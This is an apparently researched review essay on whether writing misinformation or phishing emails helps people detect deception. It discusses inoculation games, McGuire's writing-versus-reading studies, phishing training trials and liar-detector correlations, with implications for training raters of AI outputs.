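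The developers describe the results more generously in *Can a game stop vaccine misinformation?*, an article for the general public on the website of Gavi, an international vaccine alliance. They write that in all their tests both versions helped people get "much better at spotting fake vaccine information". But evil players in Study 1 did not rate manipulative posts significantly higher than Tetris players did, and the significant gains in the three studies were 0.3 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. The article mentions that the good role worked slightly better.

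People's existing views on vaccines were linked to a larger difference in discernment than either role was. In Study 3, people who intended to get a COVID-19 vaccine scored 1.04 points higher on discernment than people who did not, after adjusting for characteristics such as age, education and politics. In the same analysis, the good role added 0.46 points and the evil role 0.33. The result for vaccine intention is only a correlation, but it suggests that a rater's knowledge and beliefs about a subject could matter more than the role they play in a short exercise.

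### Recognising techniques and recognising falsehoods

A second task in Study 3 tested what players had learned. Participants read 16 new headlines and said whether each was true or false, whether it was manipulative, and which of the four techniques it used, if any. The headlines covered every combination of true or false and manipulative or not. One false but non-manipulative headline said that mRNA vaccines contain an enzyme called luciferin. A manipulative version of the claim mentioned a "66.6 solution" and included the question "what are they hiding?"

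Tetris players gave the right answer about techniques 47% of the time, compared with 53% for players of either version of Bad Vaxx. This improvement of 0.37 standard deviations is about one more correct answer out of 16 headlines. In an analysis they had not preregistered, the researchers found that the gain came from manipulative headlines. Players did not get better at recognising that a headline used no technique.

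Neither version significantly improved people's overall ability to tell true headlines from false ones. This is unsurprising, since the game teaches manipulation techniques rather than facts about vaccines. The plain luciferin headline, like the invented survey in the canal answer, contains no technique to recognise, so neither role is likely to help a rater catch such an error.

Overall accuracy at telling manipulative headlines from non-manipulative ones did not improve significantly either, even though discernment had improved in the first task. Appel and colleagues say the study may have been too small to detect such an effect. The question format may also matter. Someone who raises a post's rating from 5 to 6 has become surer that it is manipulative, but would have answered "manipulative" to a yes-or-no question both times. A rater who must accept or flag an answer has a task closer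 to the yes-or-no question.

### Whether the deceiver's viewpoint is instructive

One argument for production exercises is that people learn something from playing the deceiver that they could not learn as opponents. If so, evil players should have been better than good players at recognising techniques or at telling manipulative posts from harmless ones (discernment). They recognised techniques about equally well (a gain of 5.7 percentage points, against 5.3 for good players) and had slightly worse discernment. Given the margin of error on the pooled comparison, the evil role is unlikely to have any real advantage in discernment, at least in this game.

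This finding is more credible because the researchers might have hoped for a different result. Roozenbeek and van der Linden, who both worked on Bad Vaxx, had already built Bad News around the deceiver's role.

The reason the good role did better is less clear. Appel and colleagues suggest that it is closer to how players see themselves and gives them better practice for how they might respond to misinformation. Players in the good role have to work out how to counter a misleading post, which resembles the rating task that followed, while those in the evil role have to think about how to spread one. Thinking about how to spread misleading posts may also have led evil players to look for manipulation where there was none, but the experiments did not test that explanation.

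The difference might also come from the quality of the two versions. The researchers made the good version first and adapted it to create the evil one, so the good version may have been clearer. After Study 1, they revised the evil version to make it flow better and be more entertaining, so the role was no longer the only difference between the versions in the last two studies. The good role's lead in discernment fell from 0.32 points in Study 1 to 0.21 in Study 2 and 0.17 in Study 3. This drop is consistent with the original evil version having been poorly made, but changes of this size could easily be due to chance. Participants reported enjoying both versions about equally, so enjoyment is unlikely to explain the gap.

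The experiments provide much less evidence about the value of writing deceptions. Players of both versions engage with manipulative content and create content of their own, but within a scripted game. Appel and colleagues varied which side the player was on, not how much the player had to invent. Inventing a falsehood from scratch could be instructive even if taking the deceiver's viewpoint is not. The studies also had no group that read the same lessons without playing, so they can't show whether either role is better than a good explanation of the four techniques.

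Some newer games give players more freedom to write. *Breaking the News* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-player game in which one player, as an influencer, writes misinformation and the other, as a journalist, debunks it. Both try to win over a simulated public of five characters run by a large language model. The Studio for Narrative Spaces reports on its website that, in a study of 47 people, the game significantly improved participants' ability to identify misinformation. The study compared participants with themselves, so the improvement could have come from the writing, the debunking, the opponent's arguments or the simulated public's reactions.

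## Writing misleading headlines compared with reading about them

The Bad Vaxx experiments did not establish whether people learn from inventing falsehoods. A more direct test is to have some people write and others read. McGuire and his colleague Papageorgis first made this comparison in 1961, with defences of true beliefs rather than deceptions. The readers did better. The closest test of writing deceptions is a recent Indian experiment with misleading headlines. It left uncertain whether writing or reading helped, and writing had no clear advantage over reading.

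### Writers and readers in the 1960s

McGuire wanted beliefs that people had never heard attacked, so he used health "truisms", such as the belief that mental illness is not contagious. Vinson (1978) describes the procedure in *Resistance to Persuasion*. Writers received a sheet with a truism, a one-sentence argument against it, and space to refute that argument. Some also had an outline to work from. Readers received a finished essay that raised the opposing arguments and refuted them, and some readers underlined its most important clauses. Two days later, participants read a strong attack that used the same arguments against the truism.

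The table shows how strongly each group believed the truisms, on a scale that went up to 15.

| | Right after the exercise | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Read a refutation | 14.34 | 11.51 |
| Read and underlined a refutation | 14.13 | 11.13 |
| Wrote a refutation from an outline | 13.71 | 9.19 |
| Wrote a refutation without an outline | 13.46 | 9.46 |
| No exercise | 12.62 | 6.64 |

Readers did better than writers both times, the opposite of what the generation effect predicts. The attack lowered belief by about six points in people who had done no exercise. Reading a refutation beforehand prevented about 78% of that drop, and writing one prevented about 45%.

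The writers may have done worse because they wrote so little. Foster (1968) reports in *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength* that about half of those without an outline produced one argument or none, and those with an outline merely reworded it. Readers therefore had good answers to the attack, while many writers had hardly any. Asking raters to write deceptive outputs carries a similar risk, because those who can't think of a convincing falsehood will practise only on weak ones.

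In a later experiment that Vinson describes, McGuire varied whether the attack repeated the arguments that people had prepared for or used new ones. Readers resisted the familiar arguments better than writers did, but writers were better at resisting the new ones. McGuire thought this was because writers had seen an argument without being given an answer to it, so they had more reason to look for answers of their own.

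Other results suggest that reading prepares people poorly for new arguments, at least at first. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961), 168 students read refutations and attacks in a single session. After an attack that used the arguments they had read about, belief averaged 12.16, compared with 9.94 for people who had read no refutation. After an attack with new arguments, it averaged 9.96, so the refutation gave no protection. In another experiment, with a week between the refutation and the attack, readers did resist new arguments (8.70, against 5.73 without a refutation), perhaps because they had used the time to find more support for their beliefs.

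The writers' success against new arguments is the most encouraging early result for training raters by having them write deceptions, because raters will often meet deceptions unlike the ones they wrote. But McGuire's explanation depends on people having a belief to defend, and raters usually don't have one.

McGuire's participants also wrote defences and refutations rather than deceptions. He measured how firmly they held on to a belief rather than how well they distinguished sound arguments from unsound ones. He told his students afterwards that he had prepared the messages as propaganda, without necessarily following the evidence.

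Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, draw the same distinction between strengthening a belief and recognising misinformation. They repeated the 1961 experiment with 679 Dutch students, using only the reading version. After an attack, belief fell by 1.40 points among students who had read a refutation and by 2.22 among those who had read nothing. They left out the writing version partly because inoculation researchers no longer use it and partly because they considered the original results the same for both versions. In 1961, refutations did work better than simple supporting arguments whether people read or wrote them, but writing gave much less protection than reading.

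Foster also ran a small pilot study in which people argued against what they believed, which is closer to writing a deception. She gave psychology students five minutes to write arguments against widely accepted statements, and they produced between two and three per statement on average. Some students then moved their opinions towards what they had written, and more had done so a week later. Miller, Wozniak and colleagues, in *Counterattitudinal Advocacy as a Means of Enhancing Instructional Effectiveness*, used this effect to correct students' mistaken beliefs about psychology. Writing an essay in favour of the correct view changed those beliefs more than reading one did. Writing can therefore persuade people more than reading does, which is a drawback if the content is false. The risk is probably smaller for raters, since someone who invents an engineering survey knows that it doesn't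 exist.

Before they made Bad News, van der Linden and Roozenbeek tested a card game with 95 Dutch secondary-school students. Players chose a character, such as a conspiracy theorist, and assembled a news article to suit it. After about half an hour, players rated new fabricated articles as less reliable than did students who had watched a video instead. This result covers only fabricated articles, so the players could have become more suspicious of articles in general.

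### The Indian headline experiment

*Can Creating Misinformation Enable its Discernment?*, a 2025 preprint, describes a preregistered online experiment with 646 people in India. One group wrote misleading headlines using common fake-news tactics, another read about the tactics, and a control group did neither. Before and after these tasks, all three groups rated the reliability of true and false headlines, how willing they were to share them, and how confident they were.

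The control group helps rule out differences between the two sets of headlines as an explanation for the results, which the first Indian test of Bad News could not do.

Both the writers and the readers became better at telling true headlines from false ones. These gains disappeared when the researchers controlled for political ideology and "dark" personality traits such as narcissism and manipulativeness. The abstract describes the effects of both treatments as "imprecise". People also became less willing to share both true and false headlines, which looks more like general caution than better judgement.

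The abstract reports no advantage for writing over reading, but the experiment could have missed a modest one. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 215 people, and a simple comparison of two groups would have a margin of error of about ±0.19 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's first ratings would narrow it somewhat. The two roles in Bad Vaxx differed by only 0.14 standard deviations, which an experiment of this size would usually fail to detect.

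### Why the gains might disappear

Political ideology and personality are covariates here, meaning characteristics that researchers add to a statistical model to compare people who are alike in those respects. Random assignment makes groups similar on average, so adding covariates to a randomised experiment usually changes the estimated effect very little. Covariates that help predict the outcome also make the estimate more precise.

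Chance can still put, say, more manipulative people in one group than in another. Adjusting for such a trait then changes the estimated effect by the following amount:

(how strongly the trait predicts scores) × (the difference in the trait between the groups)

With 215 people in each group, the groups would typically differ on the trait by about 0.1 standard deviations by chance. If the trait correlates at 0.3 with scores, adjusting for it changes the estimated effect by only about 0.03 standard deviations. That could make a barely significant result non-significant, but it wouldn't eliminate a large effect.

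An effect can also seem to disappear because the new model measures something else. Researchers interested in personality often allow the effect of training to vary with a trait:

score = a + bT + cX + dTX

Here T is 1 for people who had the training and 0 for everyone else, and X is the person's score on the trait. The effect of training is b + dX, so b alone is the effect on someone whose trait score is zero. Suppose the trait scale runs from 1 to 5, b is 0 and d is 0.1. Training then helps everyone, by 0.1 points at the bottom of the scale and 0.5 points at the top, but someone who looks only at b would conclude that training did nothing. Researchers can avoid this by measuring trait scores relative to the average.

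If people answer the personality questions after the exercise, having just written misleading headlines might affect how they describe themselves. Adjusting for their answers could then remove part of a real effect.

Any of these could have happened in the Indian experiment. The disappearance of the gains is some evidence that they were weak, because a strong effect would normally remain after adjusting for chance differences between groups. It does not show that the training had no effect, or that politics and personality caused the improvement. It also gives no reason to prefer reading to writing, since both gains disappeared. When statistical models give different results, the one the researchers committed to in advance usually deserves the most weight, because they could not have chosen it for its results.

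### Creative headlines and cautious sharing

The researchers also had the invented headlines rated for qualities such as fluency and creativity. People who wrote more creative and misleading headlines were less willing to share news afterwards. *Can Creating Misinformation Enable its Discernment?* interprets this as a sign of critical evaluation. This might mean the exercise works best for people who do it well.

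This link is only a correlation, because the researchers did not decide who would write creative headlines. People who take more care over a task might both write better headlines and think harder before sharing anything. Others may have followed the news closely for years, so they know what a good fake looks like and rarely share stories. Both groups would have been cautious without the exercise. Comparing people who were equally willing to share beforehand would help, but they could still differ in other ways.

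A better test would randomly give some writers coaching or extra time, check that their headlines improved, and then see whether they judged new headlines more accurately. Measuring accuracy would be more useful than measuring willingness to share, because the more creative writers were less willing to share news in general. If they had become more discerning, their willingness to share should have fallen more for false headlines than for true ones.

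### The World Bank's chatbot game

A larger experiment appears to favour active training, but its participants wrote no misinformation. In *Find the Fake*, Dugas, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) tested a WhatsApp chatbot game in Jordan for the World Bank, with 2,851 people recruited through Facebook advertisements. Players read messages from fictional characters and judged whether each one spread misinformation. They then learned whether they were right and earned stars and badges. The lessons covered emotional language, false experts, and doctored documents or images.

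The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups. One played the full game, which included both misleading and harmless messages, and another played a short version with only misleading ones. A third group saw infographics about misinformation, a fourth saw infographics about road safety, and a fifth saw nothing. Everyone then rated six new headlines about COVID-19 from 1 (definitely not misinformation) to 4 (definitely misinformation). Three of the headlines used misinformation techniques.

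| Group | Misleading headlines | Harmless headlines | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full game | 3.22 | 1.98 | 1.25 |
| Short game | 3.34 | 2.24 | 1.09 |
| Misinformation infographics | 3.14 | 2.23 | 0.90 |
| Road-safety infographics | 3.08 | 2.19 | 0.89 |
| Nothing | 3.11 | 2.15 | 0.96 |

Discernment was 0.29 standard deviations higher after the full game than in the road-safety group, and 0.14 higher after the short game. The misinformation infographics made no significant difference.

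Dugas and colleagues call the games active inoculation and the infographics passive inoculation. But *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes active inoculation as asking people to generate their own counterarguments, and the Jordanian players did not generate any content. They practised the kind of judgement the test required and received feedback on it. Their success is evidence that practice with feedback helps, and raters could get that practice without writing deceptions.

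The infographics may also have failed because people didn't read them carefully. Only 40% of the infographic group passed all three attention checks, which asked them to reply with a particular number, and those who passed did better on the test. Inattention could help explain why readers did well in 1961 and poorly in Jordan. McGuire gave students five minutes with each passage in a supervised session, whereas people in Jordan typically spent about four minutes on all three infographics and the checks. Comparing writing with reading can therefore be unfair to reading if only the writers have to pay attention.

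Unlike the Indian results, those from Jordan were much the same with and without covariates (here age, education, gender and vaccination status), but they are less secure in other ways. Only about 69% of the 4,150 people in the dropout analysis finished the study, and those who finished the full game may have been unusually motivated. The games' effects also stopped being significant when the researchers weighted the sample to resemble Jordan's population, although weighting tends to make estimates noisier.

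The difference between the two games may be the most useful result for designing a production exercise. Players of the short game became more suspicious of misleading headlines but no better at recognising harmless ones. They also became less willing to share both kinds, by 0.33 standard deviations for misleading headlines and 0.26 for harmless ones. Players of the full game were more accurate about both kinds, and only their willingness to share misleading headlines fell. The full game was also longer (a median of 10 minutes, against 7), so the harmless examples may not explain the whole difference. Still, raters who write only deceptive answers would get the same one-sided practice as players of the short game.

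## Writing phishing emails to learn to spot them

*Hook, Line, and Sinker* (Young and Farshadkhah, 2023) defines phishing as an attempt to obtain sensitive information, or to make somebody act in a desired way, by posing as a trustworthy party in an electronic message. Some security trainers have people write phishing emails in the hope that they will then recognise real ones. This is a fuller production exercise than Bad News or Bad Vaxx, because people have to compose the deception themselves. Two small experiments had very encouraging results. But in an experiment that gave two groups the same lesson and the same amount of time, people who wrote an attack did no better than people who discussed real ones.

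### How phishing resembles rating AI outputs

Employees checking email, like evaluators, judge many items, few of which are deceptive. When the base rate (the share of items that are deceptive) is low, false alarms can outnumber correct detections. If 1 email in 100 is phishing, an employee who flags 90% of phishing emails and 5% of honest ones will flag about 5.5 honest emails for every phishing email.

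Missing a phishing email and mistaking a legitimate email for phishing both do harm. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, cite a wave of attacks in 2022 and 2023 that compromised 9,931 accounts at more than 130 organisations and cost the casino operator MGM Resorts alone an estimated $100 million. False alarms take up the time of the analysts who check reported emails, and someone who deletes a legitimate request may delay a colleague's work.

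The two tasks also differ. A suspicious reader can check an email's sender address and links, but the canal answer offers nothing similar. *Creative Persuasion* (Rajivan and Gonzalez, 2018) also points out that people generally treat security as a secondary task. Finding faults is a rater's main job, so if training fails with employees because they aren't paying attention, the same training might do more for raters.

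### Learning from a fictitious criminal

The encouraging results come from Zheng and Becker's *Phishing to Improve Detection* (2023), which reports two experiments with 183 people in total. Participants in the "adversarial" training watched a fictitious cybercriminal explain how to devise a phishing email for a particular target, then wrote targeted emails themselves. They detected phishing better than people with conventional training or none. People with conventional training were nearly three times as likely to fall for a simulated attack as those with adversarial training. *The Effects of Group Discussion and Role-playing Training on Self-efficacy* (Chen, Sacré and colleagues, 2024) summarises this result and adds that the conventional training was a video and that the experiment took place within an organisation.

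The experiments combined the video with the writing, so they did not test writing alone. The criminal's explanation may have been a better lesson than the conventional one. Zheng and Becker expect standard advice, such as checking for language errors and bad layout, to become obsolete now that generative AI can produce polished emails. People who had just heard how attackers tailor a message to its target may have been better prepared whether or not they wrote anything.

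Training that involves no writing can also outperform conventional advice. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a paper on simulated phishing campaigns, summarises a 2017 experiment by Jensen and colleagues in which some people received mindfulness training, others learned rules for spotting phishing, and a control group did neither. Ten days later, they received a fake email requesting their university login details. The mindfulness group was less likely to fall for it than either other group.

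A threefold difference between small groups is very uncertain. In a hypothetical study where an attack fools 15 of 45 people who had one kind of training and 5 of 45 who had another, the risk is three times as high in the first group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 7.6 times. Zheng and Becker call their findings promising and say that larger samples and long-term tests are still needed.

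The result for the simulated attack also can't separate skill from suspicion, because it covers only phishing emails.

### Designing an attack or discussing one

Chen and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of writing. They recruited 105 employees of a European university and gave 70 of them one of two trainings. Both took place in person, lasted 85 minutes, and included the same tutorial and real phishing emails that had targeted the university.

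In the discussion training, people examined two of the emails and then talked about them, their own experiences, and how an attacker might exploit their jobs. In the role-playing training, participants acted as hackers trying to break into the university. Teams of two to four people spent 40 minutes discussing real attacks and writing a phishing email. Each team then sent its email, along with two legitimate ones, to another team, which had to pick out the fake. The remaining 35 employees had no training.

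Between 20 and 50 days after the first questionnaire, the IT department sent everyone three simulated phishing emails that ranged from easy to difficult. The three groups did not differ in how often they clicked on the links (p = 0.999). Both trained groups reported significantly more of the emails than the untrained group, and the writers and the discussers reported them at almost the same rate.

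The writers had extra advantages: they practised picking out a fake, and they could find out whether their own email had fooled anyone. If writing an attack also had a large benefit of its own, they should have done better than the discussers. A moderate benefit is still possible, because with 35 people in each group, the margin of error on the comparison between writers and discussers was more than half as large as the benefit of either training.

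It is less clear whether either training improved detection. An employee can recognise a phishing email and ignore it rather than report it. The trained employees clicked as often as the others, so they may only have become more willing to report emails they would have noticed anyway. The results cover only phishing emails, so they don't show whether trained employees also reported legitimate emails more often. All participants knew that three tests would arrive in the coming month, so even the untrained employees may have been on guard.

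The untrained group also wasn't fully randomized. Chen and colleagues asked people when they were available, randomly assigned the popular time slots to one of the two trainings, and put people from the less popular slots in the untrained group. The comparison between writing and discussion doesn't have this problem.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Zheng and Becker, who compared writing with a conventional video. The university participants who held discussions also had to think about how an attacker might exploit them, so they may have learned much of what the writers did.

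### Exercises that did not test detection

Several other studies had people play the attacker but did not measure whether they became better at spotting attacks. In *Designing an Email Attack by Analysing the Victim's Profile*, Lappas and Karampelas (2023) had 98 military cadets and university students write a phishing email to a fictitious fighter pilot with a public social media profile. The participants then learned a step-by-step method for tailoring a message to its target and wrote to him again.

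| | Before guidance | After guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 51 | 65 |
| Emails that used nothing from the profile | 14 | 3 |
| Emails that addressed the pilot personally | 46 | 68 |
| Emails that mentioned his friends | 5 | 36 |

The later emails were clearly more personal. Lappas and Karampelas consider them more authentic but acknowledge that they did not establish whether the emails had become more believable. Everyone wrote the guided email second, so practice may explain part of the change. The researchers expect that knowing how attackers think will make people "more suspicious when they receive a phishing email".

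In *Security Awareness Training Through Experiencing the Adversarial Mindset*, Dalgaard, Janssen and colleagues (2023) had 34 office employees play a hacker in an interactive simulation to test whether seeing security from an attacker's side would motivate people to behave more safely. On a seven-point scale, employees' ratings of how serious a security breach would be rose by 1.31 points, their belief that protective measures work by 0.34, and their intention to follow security policy by 0.31. Employees seem to have become much more worried about attacks but only slightly more determined to follow the rules. The study had no comparison group, so playing the attacker may not have caused these changes.

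Young and Farshadkhah asked 58 students for feedback after a class exercise in creating phishing emails, and 97% said it would change how they dealt with email. Such intentions are weak evidence, because the employees whom Chen and colleagues trained clicked on phishing links as often as everyone else. One student had expected to be able to tell real messages from fakes, but decided after making a fake that they couldn't. This suggests that seeing how easy it is to make a convincing fake could make people less overconfident. Players of Bad News and Bad Vaxx, by contrast, became more confident in their judgements.

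### What makes an invented email succeed

Rajivan and Gonzalez studied which invented phishing emails fool people. They paid 105 people in the United States to write eight phishing emails each, starting from a real example. Another 340 people then sorted 20 emails, half of them phishing, for a fictional office manager. They could respond to an email immediately, flag it, leave it, delete it, or delete it and block the sender. The researchers told them only that the study was about how people manage email, because people who know a study is about phishing tend to raise more false alarms.

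The most successful emails resembled ordinary correspondence. Recipients were more likely to respond to notifications, reports of a problem, and messages that seemed to come from an authority, a friend or someone with a shared interest. They tended to delete offers of deals or illegal goods, possibly because these scams are familiar. Deadlines made no clear difference. The fact that dangerous emails look routine is hard to use in spotting them, because most routine-looking emails are honest.

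Writers who stuck to a few strategies were more successful than those who tried many. Rajivan and Gonzalez suggest that persistence gives people a chance to improve a strategy. Another explanation is that writers who try many strategies will also try ones that rarely work. Either way, a writer whose only aim is to fool people has a reason to keep using a strategy that works. This could be a drawback for training, because the writer would practise fewer kinds of deception and might be less prepared for unfamiliar ones.

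Neither effort nor creativity made the emails more persuasive. People who scored higher on a creativity test changed more of the text, but the amount of change was unrelated to success. But writers who started with a work-related or social message did better than those who started with an offer or a password warning. Good examples may therefore improve a production exercise more than encouragement to work hard or be original.

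Writers who won a large one-time bonus early put more effort into their later emails, but those emails were no more persuasive than other people's. Writers also earned points for changing their text. The bonus was nominally for persuading a fictional recipient, but a random draw decided who won it among writers who had made at least 50 single-character changes. Real people read the emails only afterwards.

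The experiment therefore shows how writers react to apparent success, but not how they would adapt if their pay depended on fooling real readers. Such a reward might work better because, unlike the random bonus, it would show writers which of their emails were convincing. The points for changing text may also have encouraged them to abandon strategies that worked. Rajivan and Gonzalez propose using their set-up to train people to detect phishing but leave that for future research.

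### Large trials of ordinary training

Most workplace training does not have employees write phishing emails, and large trials have found that it achieves very little. Rozema and Davis randomly assigned 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm to three groups. One group watched lecture videos and took a quiz. A second watched the same videos and then did interactive exercises in spotting suspicious features in sample emails. A small control group had no training until after the study. Each employee received one simulated phishing email within three months of the training.

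| | Employees | Clicked on the link | Reported the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 462 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Lecture | 6,023 | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| Lecture and exercises | 6,026 | 10.4% | 9.9% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The control group was small, so the comparison between trained and untrained employees has a margin of error of nearly 3 percentage points, and the trial could have missed a reduction in clicking of about 2 points from training. The comparison between the two kinds of training has a margin of error of only about 1 point, so practice at recognising phishing added almost nothing to the lecture.

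The difficulty of the email affected click rates far more than training did. Employees clicked on 7.0% of easy emails, which had many visible flaws and little connection to their work, and on 15.0% of hard ones. Rozema and Davis note that generative AI can now write convincing phishing emails without the usual flaws, and they don't know whether training can prepare people for them. Evaluators face a similar problem with fluent AI answers.

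The one hint that training helped with hard emails was that its effect on click rates was 9 to 10 percentage points more favorable for them than for easy emails. Rozema and Davis do not count this interaction as significant, although its p-value of 0.014 would normally qualify. The estimate is fragile because it depends on only 462 untrained employees, spread over three levels of difficulty. It also partly reflects that trained employees seemed to click on easy emails more often than untrained employees did.

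Other trials have had similarly poor results. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a large, long-running experiment in which half the participants saw a training page if they fell for a simulated attack. The page did not help them detect later attacks. In the training half, 801 people fell for two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half. The training was voluntary, and many people never saw the page or saw it only after their last mistake, so the trial provides little evidence about compulsory lessons. IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional association, summarises research in healthcare in which trained staff did only about 1.7% better than untrained staff.

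Nobody in these trials wrote phishing emails, so the trials don't show that doing so is useless. The training was also less demanding than in the small studies. Employees at the financial firm had to complete a vendor's standard lessons, while the university staff had volunteered for a long session in person. But the trials make Zheng and Becker's threefold difference look surprisingly large. If conventional training does almost nothing, their adversarial training must have cut people's risk to about a third of what it would be with no training. At the financial firm, the click rate would fall from about 10.5% to 3.5%. A trial with roughly 200 employees in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size, so a medium-sized company could test whether the effect is real.

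## Whether people who lie well also detect lies well

If people use the same skill to deceive and to detect deception, practising one might improve the other, and phishing exercises and fake-news games would make more sense as training. Psychologists call this supposed skill a "deception-general" ability. Some experiments have found that better liars are also better lie detectors, but others have found no link. People also seem to differ so little in how well they detect lies that lying skill could explain only small differences. In the experiments where people practised lying, researchers measured how easily they lied afterwards, but not how well they detected other people's lies.

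### The Deceptive Interaction Task

In *You can't kid a kidder* (2012), Wright, Berry and Bird measured how well the same people lied and detected lies. They seated 51 adults in circles of five or six strangers. Everyone first said whether they agreed with ten statements, such as "Smoking should be banned in all public places", so the researchers knew their real opinions.

On each turn, one person picked up a card with a topic and an instruction to lie or tell the truth. They spent about 20 seconds arguing for their real opinion or the opposite one, and everyone else judged whether they meant it. The roles changed at random. Each person spoke 10 or 20 times and lied half the time. The most credible speaker and the most accurate judge each won £50, so speakers had a reason to sound honest whether or not they were lying.

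Each person received two d′ scores. The detector score measured how well they told other people's lies from truths. The liar score measured how well the others told that person's lies from truths, so a low score meant a good liar. For example, someone in a group of five who makes five true and five false statements gets 20 verdicts on the truths and 20 on the lies. If listeners judge 12 of the lies and 8 of the truths to be false, the person's liar score is 0.51. If they judge 10 of each to be false, the score is 0. The liar score only shows whether a person's lies stand out from their truths, so someone who always sounds dishonest can count as a good liar.

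The two scores correlated at −0.35, so people whose lies were harder to spot tended to be better at spotting lies. Differences in lying skill accounted for about 12% of the variation in detection. Overall, people judged 54.1% of statements correctly.

Neither skill was related to questionnaire measures of empathy or of how well people could identify and describe their own emotions. IQ made no apparent difference either, but only 31 people took the IQ test, so the experiment could have missed a moderate link. In *Police, personality and the ability to deceive*, Semrad and Scott-Parker also found no relationship between emotional intelligence and lying skill among 50 Australian police trainees.

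Hesitation may partly explain the link between lying well and detecting lies. People took 6.5 seconds on average to start lying and 4.6 seconds to start telling the truth, and the gap tended to be smaller for better liars. Wright and his colleagues suggest that listeners treated a delay as a sign of lying.

### Later tests

The same laboratory repeated the experiment with 75 people and found a stronger correlation of −0.47 (Wright, Berry and colleagues, 2015, *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive*). But overall accuracy was 51.5%, not significantly better than guessing.

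Results from elsewhere are weaker. Semrad, Scott-Parker and Vanags (2022), in *DeceIT and Personality*, found no relationship between the ability to lie and the ability to detect lies among 84 Australian students, and concluded that these are probably separate skills. A study of that size would have had about a 90% chance of finding a true correlation as large as the one in the first experiment.

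*Behind Bars and Lies* reports a later test in a Romanian maximum-security prison, where people might be expected to get more practice at deceiving and being deceived. Dolan (2025) covered it for the news site PsyPost in *Dark personality traits are associated with poorer lie detection among incarcerated individuals*, and Turi (2025) gives the detailed results in her doctoral thesis, *Dark Personality and Interpersonal Deception in Prison*. Turi and her colleagues had 80 prisoners and 60 members of the public play a version of the task in groups of six.

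The table reverses the signs, so a positive correlation means that better liars were better detectors.

| Study | People | Correlation | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues, 2012 | 51 | 0.35 | 0.08 to 0.57 |
| Wright and colleagues, 2015 | 75 | 0.47 | 0.27 to 0.63 |
| Semrad and colleagues | 84 students | No link found | |
| Turi, general public | 60 | 0.28 | 0.02 to 0.52 |
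| Turi, prisoners | 80 | −0.04 | −0.27 to 0.18 |

The link between lying well and detecting lies was weak among the public and absent among prisoners. According to Dolan, the prisoners were also worse at detecting lies, though one would expect them to be better if living among deceptive people sharpened both skills. But the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.06), so the experiment doesn't establish that prison removes the link.

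It is also a poor test of whether practice at lying helps people detect lies, because nobody measured how often the prisoners lied. Only nine were in prison for crimes such as fraud and forgery, compared with 35 for murder or other serious violence. Prisoners with earlier convictions were slightly better at detecting lies, which might reflect experience, but those who scored higher on a personality measure of deceitfulness were slightly worse (a correlation of −0.22).

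In *Are Criminals Better Lie Detectors?*, Schindler, Wagner and colleagues (2021) also found no advantage for offenders. They ran two studies of men to try to confirm earlier research suggesting that offenders were better than other people at telling true messages from false ones. Offenders did worse than students in the first study and about as well as clinic staff in the second, and the combined results showed no significant difference.

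### How little people differ in detecting lies

People may hardly differ in their ability to detect lies, which would leave little variation for lying skill to explain. The main evidence is a meta-analysis by the psychologists Bond and DePaulo, which covered 247 samples and 12,704 judges. Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018) describe its results in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*.

Bond and DePaulo estimated reliability, which is how consistently people score across different items. At 0, differences between people's scores are pure luck, and at 1, luck plays no part. Researchers usually want at least 0.70. The estimates for the ability to detect lies were only 0.13 and 0.22, depending on the method, while those for how easily others could detect a person's lies and truths were 0.67 and 0.70. The outcome therefore depends much more on who is speaking than on who is judging. People who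 were better at recognising lies were also no better at recognising truths (a correlation of −0.09), although a general skill should have improved both.

Law and colleagues looked for larger differences by having English speakers judge people speaking German, so the judges had to rely on voice and appearance. They also tested native German speakers. Neither group showed reliable differences in ability.

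Low reliability limits how strongly two scores can correlate:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of lying score × reliability of detection score)

With Bond and DePaulo's higher reliability estimates, even a perfect correlation between skill at lying and skill at detecting lies would produce an observed correlation of only √(0.70 × 0.22), or about 0.39. The 2012 result is close to that limit and the 2015 result is above it. Either chance inflated these correlations or the Deceptive Interaction Task measures detection more reliably than other tests do.

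Some evidence supports the second explanation. Each person in the 2015 experiment judged 64 statements. If everyone had guessed, their accuracy scores would have had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, but the actual figure was 9. Some of the extra variation could be because some groups had worse liars, which made their task easier. Wright, Berry and Bird (2013), in *Deceptively simple*, argue that judges in most other research miss useful cues because they watch recordings instead of meeting the liar. But Bond and DePaulo found that judges differed little in ability even when they had interacted with the speakers.

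### Why a correlation does not show that practice transfers

Suppose that each skill has two parts:

lying = shared ability + skill specific to lying

detecting = shared ability + skill specific to detecting

People with more of the shared ability will tend to be better at both lying and detecting lies, which produces a correlation. But practice at lying might improve only the part specific to lying, which would leave detection unchanged. The correlation doesn't show which part practice changes.

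Good liars might also detect lies well because of motivation rather than a shared deception skill. Someone who badly wanted to win £50 may have tried harder in both roles. Detecting lies could also make someone a better liar, since a person who notices that liars hesitate can avoid hesitating.

One result from the 2015 experiment suggests that experience of lying doesn't make people better at detecting lies. People who considered lying more acceptable were better liars (a correlation of 0.25 with the sign reversed), and Wright and colleagues suggest this may be because they lie more and so get more practice. Yet they were no better at detecting lies (−0.02). This evidence is indirect because the researchers did not measure how much practice people had.

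Even if lying skill caused all of the observed link, the benefit would be small. In the 2012 experiment, accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points. Someone who improved at lying by a full standard deviation would gain about 3 points in accuracy (0.35 × 8.7), which would take an average person from 54% to 57%. A short exercise probably wouldn't improve someone's lying that much.

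### What practice at lying changes

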